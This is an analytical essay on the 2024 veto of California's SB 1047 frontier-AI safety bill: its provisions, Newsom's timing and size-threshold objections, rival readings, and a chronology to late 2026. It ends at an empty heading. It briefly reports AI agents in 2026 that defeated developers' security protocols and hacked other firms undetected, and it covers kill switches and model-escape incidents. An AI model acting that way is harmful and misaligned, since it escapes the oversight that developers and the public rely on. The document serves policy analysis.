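# Timing arguments in the veto of California's SB 1047

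## The bill, the veto and what followed

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have put legal safety duties on the companies developing the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The Legislature passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

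In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, and that it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The first is a targeting objection, the claim that a rule covers the wrong models, firms or uses, and it would apply at any date. The second sounds more like a timing objection, the claim that a rule comes too early because the evidence or the remedies are not ready. Newsom never defined "trajectory analysis", but it seems to mean evidence on how AI systems and their capabilities are developing.

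The difference matters because an objection to a bill's timing can stop applying later. Two years after the veto, Newsom was asking his agencies how to introduce several safeguards of the kind he had rejected. What SB 1047 contained and when its parts would have taken effect largely determine whether the evidence had by then become strong enough to support the bill, the bill had been justified from the start, or the new proposals differ from the old ones.

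### Frontier models and the promises of 2024

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually identify these models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion) at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered new models made by fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on additional data, if that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In the spring of 2024 no public model was large enough to be covered, according to Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill and whose letter appears in the committee analysis on CalMatters' *SB 1047* page. The bill was written for future models, which its backers expected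 soon.

By then, some developers had published safety frameworks, which are written plans for finding and reducing severe risks from their models. Anthropic released one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A typical framework lists a few dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. It describes tests for those capabilities and commits the company to extra precautions if a model does too well on them. No American law required a company to have such a plan or follow it.

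Wiener presented SB 1047 as a modest step. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes him calling the bill a "commonsense measure" and describes its purpose as codifying commitments that large AI companies had already made. After the veto, Wiener called the labs' commitments admirable in a statement on the California Senate website, but said that voluntary ones "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

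### What the final text required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), turned on one defined term, "critical harm". It covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
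- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and to put in place a written "safety and security protocol", a safety framework with legal force. The protocol would have had to set out a testing procedure, the conditions for a shutdown, and requirements specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the full one on request, and review the protocol every year.

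The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. This standard, familiar from negligence law, required sensible precautions but not a guaranteed result. A court deciding whether a developer had met it could weigh the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. Industry practice would therefore have helped to set the legal standard. The developer also had to assess a model's dangers before releasing it or putting it to ordinary use, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

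Shutdown capability meant the ability to promptly halt the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy or derivative under the developer's control. It did not cover copies that other people ran on their own machines, which matters for models whose developers publish the weights (the trained model's numerical parameters). The attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction to force a halt, because the bill did not let state officials order one directly.

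Several of the bill's provisions were meant to let outsiders monitor developers. Each year, the bill required a developer to hire an independent auditor, publish a redacted audit report, and have a senior executive sign a statement of compliance. It also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm in one of four ways: a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use to cause or materially enable critical harm. The bill protected employees and contractors who reported violations or unreasonable risks to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and it required developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

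The attorney general was mainly responsible for enforcement. The largest civil penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only when a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer's safety protocol was inadequate but had not yet harmed or endangered anyone, the attorney general could still seek an injunction. The final bill therefore allowed these penalties before any harm occurred only if there was an imminent threat to public safety.

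The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other four. The agency would have written regulations and guidance, which needed the board's approval to take effect. The bill gave the board no power to license models.

Only some of these provisions had a start date. The rest would have followed California's default rule, under which an ordinary statute signed in September takes effect on the following January 1. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the bill as non-urgent, so these provisions would not have taken effect sooner.

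| Provision | When it would have begun |
|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | January 1, 2025, before a training run |
| Reasonable care and the bar on unreasonably risky release | January 1, 2025 |
| Shutdown capability | January 1, 2025, before a training run |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | January 1, 2025 |
| Whistleblower protection | January 1, 2025 |
| Statement of compliance | January 1, 2025; first due within 30 days of a model's first release or ordinary use |
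| Lawsuits for injunctions and damages | January 1, 2025 |
| Penalties based on training cost | Harms and imminent threats from January 1, 2026 |
| Annual third-party audits | January 1, 2026 |
| Board of Frontier Models, nine members | January 1, 2026 |
| State regulations on compute thresholds and audits, and safety guidance | Due by January 1, 2027, then yearly |

The bill's staggered deadlines complicate the argument that it was premature. The protocol would have been due about three months after signature and the first audits fifteen months after signature at the earliest. The state's binding rules for auditors might have come a year after that, so developers could have spent 2026 commissioning audits under best practices that the state had not yet turned into regulations. The yearly updates would also have let the agency adjust the computing threshold as the technology changed, although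 the $100 million cost floor would have stayed in the statute.

Two less discussed parts of the bill concerned computing clusters. Operators of large clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' resources. The bill also called for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the Legislature funded it.

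### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21, and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 on August 29. Published tallies do not all agree, and the two Senate votes are easy to confuse. The counts here come from the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which gives the journal page for each vote and lists the 48 Assembly members who voted yes. Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, gives the same counts.

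The text changed a great deal on the way. In the spring versions a developer could escape some duties by determining, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. Wiener dropped that exemption in June. The larger revision came in mid-August, in response to industry advice as Bustamante describes it, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee sent the bill to the floor with amendments. The successive summaries that CalMatters reproduces show what went:

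- a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certifications and charged them fees;
- the penalty of perjury for a false certification, which became an ordinary statement of compliance to the attorney general;
- the wider test for blocking a release, which had barred it where there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The August text kept the words "unreasonable risk" but changed "can" to "will" and "enable" to "materially enable".

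The amendments weakened the bill in most respects, but they moved the first audits forward from 2028 in the July text to 2026 in the August text.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. The supporters on record in April 2024 were mostly AI safety organizations and small technology firms, but also included a California ironworkers' council. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies about the technology's risks.

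The California Chamber of Commerce and the main technology trade associations opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress, one of those associations, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers, and a coalition of industry groups wanted California to follow federal guidance that was still being prepared. Prominent researchers also objected. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the critics.

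The Legislature did not override the veto. An override requires two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate's August vote for the bill had met that threshold, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that recurs in disputes over when to regulate a new technology. Early on, society can change the technology easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, firms, users and whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. People who want to wait for evidence worry that a law written in ignorance may burden the wrong things and prove hard to repeal, while people who want to act early worry about losing leverage, a government's practical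 ability to impose duties on developers. The dilemma does not settle which side is right. Its severity depends on how fast knowledge improves, how fast leverage shrinks (if it does), and how easily legislators can correct a mistaken rule. Collingridge put much of his hope in the last of these and advised keeping decisions easy to reverse.

### Chronology, 2024 to 2026

- **September 29, 2024.** Newsom vetoes SB 1047. In a statement announcing the veto he says he is working with Li and other experts on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).
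- **June 2025.** The expert group that Newsom convened publishes its report on frontier AI.
- **September 29, 2025.** A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signs SB 53, a law on the safety and transparency of frontier models that builds on the report. It takes effect in 2026.
- **2026.** A series of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, comes to light. In the recitals to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom describes agents that defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.
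- **September 2026.** Newsom signs SB 813, which sets up state recognition of independent verification organizations to assess AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.
- **September 18, 2026.** Newsom issues the executive order. It gives the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise on independent verifiers inside the labs, independent checks on safety frameworks, a verified "kill switch", and wider incident reporting. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill.
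- **November 18, 2026.** The state releases its recommendations. As summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include state-set baseline standards, mandatory independent testing, state authority to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.
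- **December 1, 2026.** Newsom says he will issue a further order the following week, so that agencies can prepare for AI safety bills that four lawmakers have drafted from the recommendations. A new Legislature is due to be sworn in on December 7, and Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, judges it more likely that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would be the one to call any special session on them.

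## What the veto message says about timing

In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom never used the word "premature" about SB 1047, though some of the coverage attributed that view to him. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), for example, describes him as viewing the bill as "premature and overly sweeping". His remarks on timing appear among his objections to the bill's targets. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before it acts, but a few sentences later he refused to "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis".

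Newsom gave the technology's youth as a reason for flexible rules when he wrote, "Adaptability is critical as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy." "Still in its infancy" is the phrase in the message that sounds most like a plea for delay, but Newsom took it for granted that the state was already regulating, although "race" may hint that it was going too fast.

### The argument in numbered premises

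Newsom did not lay out his reasoning step by step. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. California should act before a major catastrophe, with proactive guardrails and enforceable consequences for bad actors.
2. AI capabilities are growing quickly, and the methods for preventing catastrophic harm are changing quickly too.
3. A regulatory framework therefore has to keep pace with the technology.
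4. A California-only law may be justified, especially if Congress does nothing, but it must rest on empirical evidence, including an analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities are heading.
5. SB 1047 does not rest on such an analysis.
6. SB 1047 also selects models by cost and size, and ignores whether a system works in a high-risk setting, takes part in critical decisions or handles sensitive data.
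7. California can get a better law soon enough that going without this one in the meantime is the smaller risk.

Therefore the governor should return the bill and work on another.

Newsom stated roughly the first six. The seventh is missing from his message, but the argument needs it, because someone who accepted the other six might still sign a flawed bill if the alternative was a long stretch with no law. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, addressed this gap in a statement published alongside Senator Scott Wiener's in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office. Calvin said catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly", which made the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble". He didn't estimate how quickly, and Newsom didn't estimate how long a better law would take.

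The message also has a smaller gap. Newsom wrote that any framework must keep pace with AI, but he never quite said that SB 1047 would fail to. California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which his press office released the same day, fills this gap by describing the bill as falling short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution".

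Newsom argues that neither the evidence nor the remedies are ready, and that a fixed rule would become outdated. Delay affects each of these three claims differently. His other objection, to the bill's use of cost and size, concerns which models it targets.

### What delay could cure

The phrase "not informed by" is ambiguous. Newsom may have meant that no adequate trajectory analysis existed in September 2024, in which case it makes sense to wait for one. Or he may have meant that the bill's drafters had not used good evidence that was already available, a problem that a redraft could fix without waiting for new research.

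Newsom's actions support the first interpretation, since the California Governor's Office announced on the day of the veto that outside experts would help the state develop such an analysis. Wiener responded to the second, saying that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill and that any implication that it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". Expert authorship is a reason to take a bill seriously, but it is not a forecast of AI capabilities. If Newsom meant that nobody had made an adequate forecast, Wiener's reply does not address that point.

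Newsom seems to have had a second standard of evidence in mind besides the trajectory analysis. He praised federal work against "demonstrable risks to public safety" and state bills on "specific, known risks". Twelve days earlier at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce, he had said he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quotes him later in the same conversation: "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?"

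A trajectory analysis is a forecast, so it could justify a law about models that nobody has built yet, as SB 1047 was when Wiener introduced it. A demonstrable risk seems to require something that a model can already do. Lawmakers could still act before anyone is harmed, because a test might show that a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen long before anyone uses it that way. Newsom never said whether a dangerous test result would be enough, or which of the two standards a later bill had to meet.

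Some evidence would not become available during any acceptable delay. The most direct proof that frontier models can cause a catastrophe would be a catastrophe, and Newsom had ruled out waiting for one. Trajectory analysis is also never finished, because each forecast has to be checked against the next generation of models.

Newsom gave much less space to the claim about remedies. In his paragraph on size thresholds, he observed that "strategies and solutions" for catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", but he drew no explicit conclusion. The natural one is that a statute might lock in a poor method. Waiting would help with that, because tests get better and the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body Newsom pointed to, was still developing its guidance. But if remedies keep changing for as long as capabilities do, they will never be ready, and Newsom did not indicate how settled they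 had to be.

The worry also applies less to SB 1047 than it would to a more prescriptive bill, because SB 1047 left developers to write and revise their own protocols. Newsom wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", which suggests that he thought some protocols were already worth adopting. His argument might have been stronger against the bill's audits, which could have begun before the state had rules for them, but he did not mention the audits.

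Delay does very little to help regulation keep pace with the technology, because a fixed rule written in 2026 starts to go out of date that same year. A rule that somebody can update works better. SB 1047 was partly designed this way, with adjustable computing thresholds that include the one for fine-tuned models in the bill text on ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The $100 million cost test would have moved only with inflation, according to a law firm's analysis on Inside Global Tech. So the state could have followed changes in how much computing a dangerous model needs, as long as the model stayed expensive. If dangerous models had come to cost $20 million each, the Legislature would have had to amend the statute to cover them. Drafters might learn which numbers to leave adjustable by waiting a year or two, but they could also learn that from a law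 in force.

### Rival readings

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, thinks timing was hardly the issue. On the day of the veto he wrote that Newsom "doesn't worry about premature regulation" but does worry about rules for what a model can do in general, rather than how people use it. If he is right, Newsom would have objected just as much to the same bill in 2030. A good deal of evidence fits this reading. Newsom complained of "stringent standards" for "even the most basic functions" of a large system. His office also advertised 17 AI bills that he had signed in the previous 30 days, many of them about particular uses such as deepfakes, digital replicas of actors and messages to patients. At Dreamforce he had called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical" than SB 1047, as Bloomberg reported.

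The trajectory sentence is a problem for Krishnan's reading, and his quotation from the message stops a few lines before it. A governor who wanted to regulate only uses would have little need for a forecast of frontier models' capabilities, yet Newsom had just asked for one. Krishnan knew about the request and mildly welcomed it as a way of learning more, but he did not treat it as evidence about the veto. He is probably right about where most of Newsom's objections lay, but he goes too far in dropping timing altogether.

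Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, went through the message line by line in his newsletter, thezvi. He agrees with Krishnan that Newsom wanted to regulate uses and to act before harm occurred, but he cannot see why someone who wanted to act early would veto SB 1047. He describes the bill's main effect as requiring anyone who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol of their own choosing. He finds Newsom's call for protocols and proactive guardrails "hard to reconcile" with objecting to that requirement. His point about protocols is fair, but his summary understates the bill's scope. SB 1047 would also have imposed a duty of reasonable care, barred unreasonably risky releases and allowed the attorney general to sue, and a governor could want the protocols without these other provisions.

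Mowshowitz also doubts that Newsom meant what he wrote. Before the veto, Newsom had worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as TechCrunch reported. In the message, he objected that the bill left smaller models out. Mowshowitz thinks Newsom obviously would not have signed a version that covered them, and suspects the veto was motivated by concern for the industry, lobbying, or presidential ambition.

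Newsom's account of his deliberations does not help him much here. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he calls SB 1047 the kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". In the same article, his aides reject the idea that he is too slow to regulate. None of this establishes a motive. A bad motive would not weaken the argument in the message, but it would make the message a poor guide to what Newsom would sign later. Mowshowitz listed AI incidents among the things that might change Newsom's mind, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, ties the governor's "change of tune" two years later to growing public alarm.

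Wiener's charge of inconsistency was the briefest. He said Newsom had objected "that the risks are urgent but we must move with caution", and also that the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. Both men started from the speed of AI progress. Newsom took it as a reason for adaptable rules, while Wiener said that regulators must take "decisive action" because the risks advance along with the systems.

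### Whether urgency and caution conflict

Newsom could want a law soon and still reject this one without contradicting himself. The demand to act before a catastrophe sets a latest date for legislation, and the demand to act on evidence sets an earliest date. They conflict only if the earliest date falls after the latest, and in September 2024 nobody knew either date. His objection to the bill's targeting is even easier to reconcile with wanting a law soon, because a person who thinks a bill is badly aimed can reject it however urgent the problem is.

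The timing argument depends on a short wait, which Newsom's office promised. He said in the press release that California would work toward a solution "thoughtfully — and swiftly" and that he would keep working with the Legislature in its next session. If that had gone to plan, an ordinary bill passed in 2025 would have taken effect on January 1, 2026, the same day that SB 1047's audits and its penalties based on training cost would have begun. The veto would then have left California without the bill's other main duties for about one year. That gap is minor if the year is uneventful and the replacement is as strong. Newsom wrote that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable", but he did not commit himself to any of SB 1047's particular duties.

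Newsom could also have signed the bill and fixed it afterwards. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested starting with rules for the bigger models and widening them later. Krishnan rejects this approach. He thinks lawmakers should not pass even a light bill while they are unclear about what good it will do, and he thought there was no evidence yet for the gravest risks SB 1047 addressed.

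Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce were closer to Krishnan's position. According to TechCrunch, he indicated that people had probably overstated how much the bill would disrupt the industry overnight. He feared the effect of "signing wrong bills over the course of a few years", which he said could badly hurt the state's competitiveness. This was his clearest public statement about the harm of legislating too early, but he left it out of the veto message. It also slightly weakens his case, because if bad laws do their damage over several years, the Legislature has that time to amend them, provided it has the votes.

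Wiener's complaint about procedure is more awkward for Newsom than the charge of contradiction. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes to the bill". He also told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill moved through the Legislature. Lawmakers were rewriting SB 1047 until late August, so if Newsom wanted a better law soon, asking for amendments that summer would have been the quickest way to get one.

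People disagreed about whether the veto was cautious. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that officials who could not predict the bill's effect on the industry may have thought a veto "the safer step". *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (Bailey, 2024) also describes the veto as a cautious approach to regulating a new technology. Kousser and Bailey were referring to the risk of a bad law, whereas Calvin, who called the veto a gamble, was referring to the risk from the models.

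### Whether Newsom named a condition for a later bill

The closest Newsom came to saying what had to change before he would sign a bill was to require that a later one be "informed by" a trajectory analysis. This is a condition about procedure, and he did not specify a method, a deadline or a result. It is therefore unclear from the message whether he would have wanted a weaker law, or none, if the experts had found that capabilities were leveling off, or whether SB 1047 itself would have become acceptable to him if they had found progress speeding up.

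Krishnan, by contrast, said what would lead him to support pre-emptive regulation. He wanted forecasts of what larger models will do, roughly as rigorous as those in climate science, and reasons to believe that developers were hiding dangerous capabilities or flaws. That standard may be too high, but people could at least argue about whether the evidence had met it.

Nothing else in the message sets a condition for when to legislate. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially without action by Congress, but that is more about who should legislate than when. He cited the federal guidance as an example of good work and did not ask the state to wait until it was finished. The California Governor's Office was already studying AI threats to energy infrastructure, and planned to study water in the coming year and communications shortly after, but Newsom did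 not make any frontier-model bill wait for those studies. He named no level of capability or kind of incident that would make a law timely. The only event he mentioned was a major catastrophe, and he said the state should not wait for one before acting.

This left Newsom to decide when the condition was met. The California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) describes the experts' draft as resting on an "empirical, science-based analysis" of what frontier models can do and the dangers that come with it. This nearly repeats the September 2024 wording but omits the word "trajectory". When Newsom signed SB 53 six months later, the California Governor's Office (2025) said that the new law built on the experts' recommendations. It is impossible to judge from the veto message whether the omission mattered, because Newsom had never explained what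 "trajectory" added.

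## The objection that the bill regulated models by size

Newsom objected that the cost of training a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and he asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He added that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and that the bill ignored where people deploy a system and what they use it for. He concluded that a law focused only on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

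On this view, the bill misses small models that are dangerous and burdens large ones that are harmless. Any rule that uses a proxy, as this one uses size for danger, makes both kinds of mistake, so the dispute is over how often the bill would make them and whether a better alternative was available.

### The thresholds in the two laws

A size threshold is a legal cut-off based on training computation, training cost or company revenue. The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 combined computation with cost, while SB 53, as enacted, combines computation with revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

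| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Training cost | More than $100 million, at average cloud prices when training starts | No test |
| Company revenue | No test | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, for most duties |
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Only a "foundation model": broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks |
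| Fine-tuning a covered model | Makes a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations or more, if the cost exceeds $10 million | No separate threshold |
| Updating | An agency resets the computation thresholds by January 1, 2027, then yearly; dollar amounts follow inflation | The Department of Technology recommends changes by January 1, 2027, then yearly; the Legislature decides |

To be covered under SB 1047's main tests, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the two thresholds coincide. If the price fell to 50 cents, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations without the bill covering the model. The agency could not have corrected this, because it could adjust only the computation thresholds. Supporters presented the fixed dollar threshold as a protection for small developers. In his *Guide to SB 1047*,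 Zvi Mowshowitz assured anyone below the cost thresholds that only another law could bring them under the bill.

The fine-tuning threshold was also high, at 30 percent of the main one. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the computation used in the main training run. The largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, took about 14 percent. Hardly anyone who adapted a covered model would therefore have become a developer under the bill. However, the original developer's safety protocol would have had to explain how its tests assessed the risks from later modifications.

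### Whether computation tracks danger

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue in detail for starting with computation. Models trained with more computation tend to predict their data better, and better prediction tends to bring greater capability. A developer can estimate before training how much computation a model will use, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check the amount. A developer who cuts computation to escape a rule will usually get a weaker model.

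Capability tests come closer to measuring danger, but they require a model to test. Several of SB 1047's duties, including protection against theft, began before training. Newsom's alternative of evaluating actual risks would therefore still need a simple first filter to determine which models to evaluate and which developers must take precautions before they have a model to test.

The same researchers call computation an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that it should generally not decide, on its own, which precautions a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as "a very imperfect proxy" because computation is a guide to capability, which is itself only a guide to risk.

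SB 1047 met this standard in part. It barred the release of a model only if the model posed an unreasonable risk, however large it was. But size alone determined whether a developer needed the protocol, the audits and the shutdown capability. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on computation if regulators can later remove those that prove unnecessary. The final bill gave developers no way to drop the audits by showing that a very large model was harmless. The spring versions had allowed something like this through the exemption that Wiener removed in June. The lack of such a provision is a better argument against the bill's use of size than the ones Newsom made.

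Work from 2025 and 2026 gives more reasons to doubt a fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. It adds that developers can improve a finished model by letting it use more computation on each answer, and can make a small model nearly as capable as a large one by distillation, which usually means training it on the large one's outputs. Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as increasing training computation 5 to 20 times. By those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, might perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

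Better accounting can fix some of this. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, largely to keep distillation from becoming a loophole. SB 53 partly does this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting these because they considered it impractical and the amounts too small to matter. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 clearly states whether the computation used to train a large model counts toward a small one distilled from it.

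*The Closing Window* (2026), which concerns governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training, which splits a run among many small sites, threatens the first condition. It could have let customers who rent computing power avoid SB 1047's checks, which would have applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. It would not have exempted the model itself, because the bill counted the total computation used in training.

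The second condition has already failed for some harms. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that actors can run several kinds of harmful campaign with amounts of computing that current controls don't restrict. With the computation used for a single academic experiment, someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. That is a serious problem, but far less severe than the mass casualties in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. The study also tested lowering the threshold and found that this would disrupt a good deal of ordinary work. The workloads it compared included spam detection, call transcription and protein structure prediction.

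The evidence supports using computation to compare models built at about the same time with similar methods, but it gives much less support to a threshold that stays the same for years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *The Closing Window* both argue mainly from mechanisms, so they are better evidence that a threshold becomes outdated than of how quickly it does. It is even uncertain whether regulators should raise or lower an outdated threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, but Heim and Koessler point out that regulators should raise it if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk.

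### A biology model and a general model

A hypothetical pair of models shows how the tests work. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a small unit of data such as part of a word or a few letters of DNA. Suppose a company trains a specialized biology model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of genetic data. That takes:

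6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 operations

Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A company that rents these chips for $2 an hour and runs them at an average of 40 percent of full speed would pay about $1.1 million for a training run of 2.4 × 10^23 operations. If the company also trained a general model with 500 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, it would need 3 × 10^26 operations, 1,250 times as many, and pay about $1.3 billion. Newer chips would reduce both costs, but the larger one would have to fall by more than nine-tenths to be under $100 million.

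SB 1047 would have covered the general model but not the biology model, which is below the bill's computation threshold by a factor of about 400 and its cost threshold by a factor of about 90. SB 53 also covers only the general model. If the company has $2 billion in revenue, it must meet all of the law's requirements for the general model, but its revenue doesn't bring the biology model under the law, because that model uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. The biology model probably isn't a foundation model under SB 53 either, because it produces only one kind of output.

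If the company made the biology model a thousand times larger, SB 1047 would have covered it, because the bill applied to any sufficiently large and expensive AI model, general or not. SB 53, which Newsom signed, probably would not cover it, although lawyers could argue about how general a biology model's output is. SB 53 is therefore slightly narrower than the vetoed bill on the example Newsom raised.

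Supporters' main reply to the point about small models is that the gap should be filled with a second rule. The federal government already had one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The $1.1 million biology model would have exceeded the lower threshold. California could have copied that threshold in a separate bill, or in SB 1047 itself if Newsom had asked over the summer. The agency could not have added it later by regulation, because the $100 million floor would have remained.

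Other states have tried different ways of reaching smaller models. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. This would include some of a large developer's cheaper models, but not those that cost less than $5 million.

### Models or uses

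Newsom also objected that SB 1047 covered even a large system's most basic functions. He wanted rules that depend on how people use a system, which no threshold could provide.

This approach suits harms from a known deployment, such as a hospital using a model to decide which patients to treat first, because the hospital knows how it is using the model and a regulator can find the hospital. It suits SB 1047's critical harms much less well. Someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using it in a registered high-risk setting and will not obey a rule about permitted uses. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz describes the choice as between requiring developers to build such systems safely and restricting what developers may tell people to do with them, "with no way to enforce that on users". Wiener made a similar point to KQED, saying that people already try to attack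 power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier for them.

The complaint about basic functions also misdescribes the bill slightly. A business that used a covered model to sort its email would have had no duties under SB 1047, because the duties fell on the model's developer and, for the customer checks, on operators of large computing clusters. The developer would still have had those duties if all its customers were sorting email, and it might have passed on the cost. Chamber of Progress has this burden in mind when it warns, in Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, that rules based on computing costs could be overinclusive.

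A state can regulate AI both by model size and by use, and California has done so. None of the use-specific bills that Newsom signed in the month before the veto would have conflicted with a separate duty on the developers of very large models. His objection is a reason not to rely on SB 1047 alone, but the bill's supporters were not proposing that.

### The "false sense of security"

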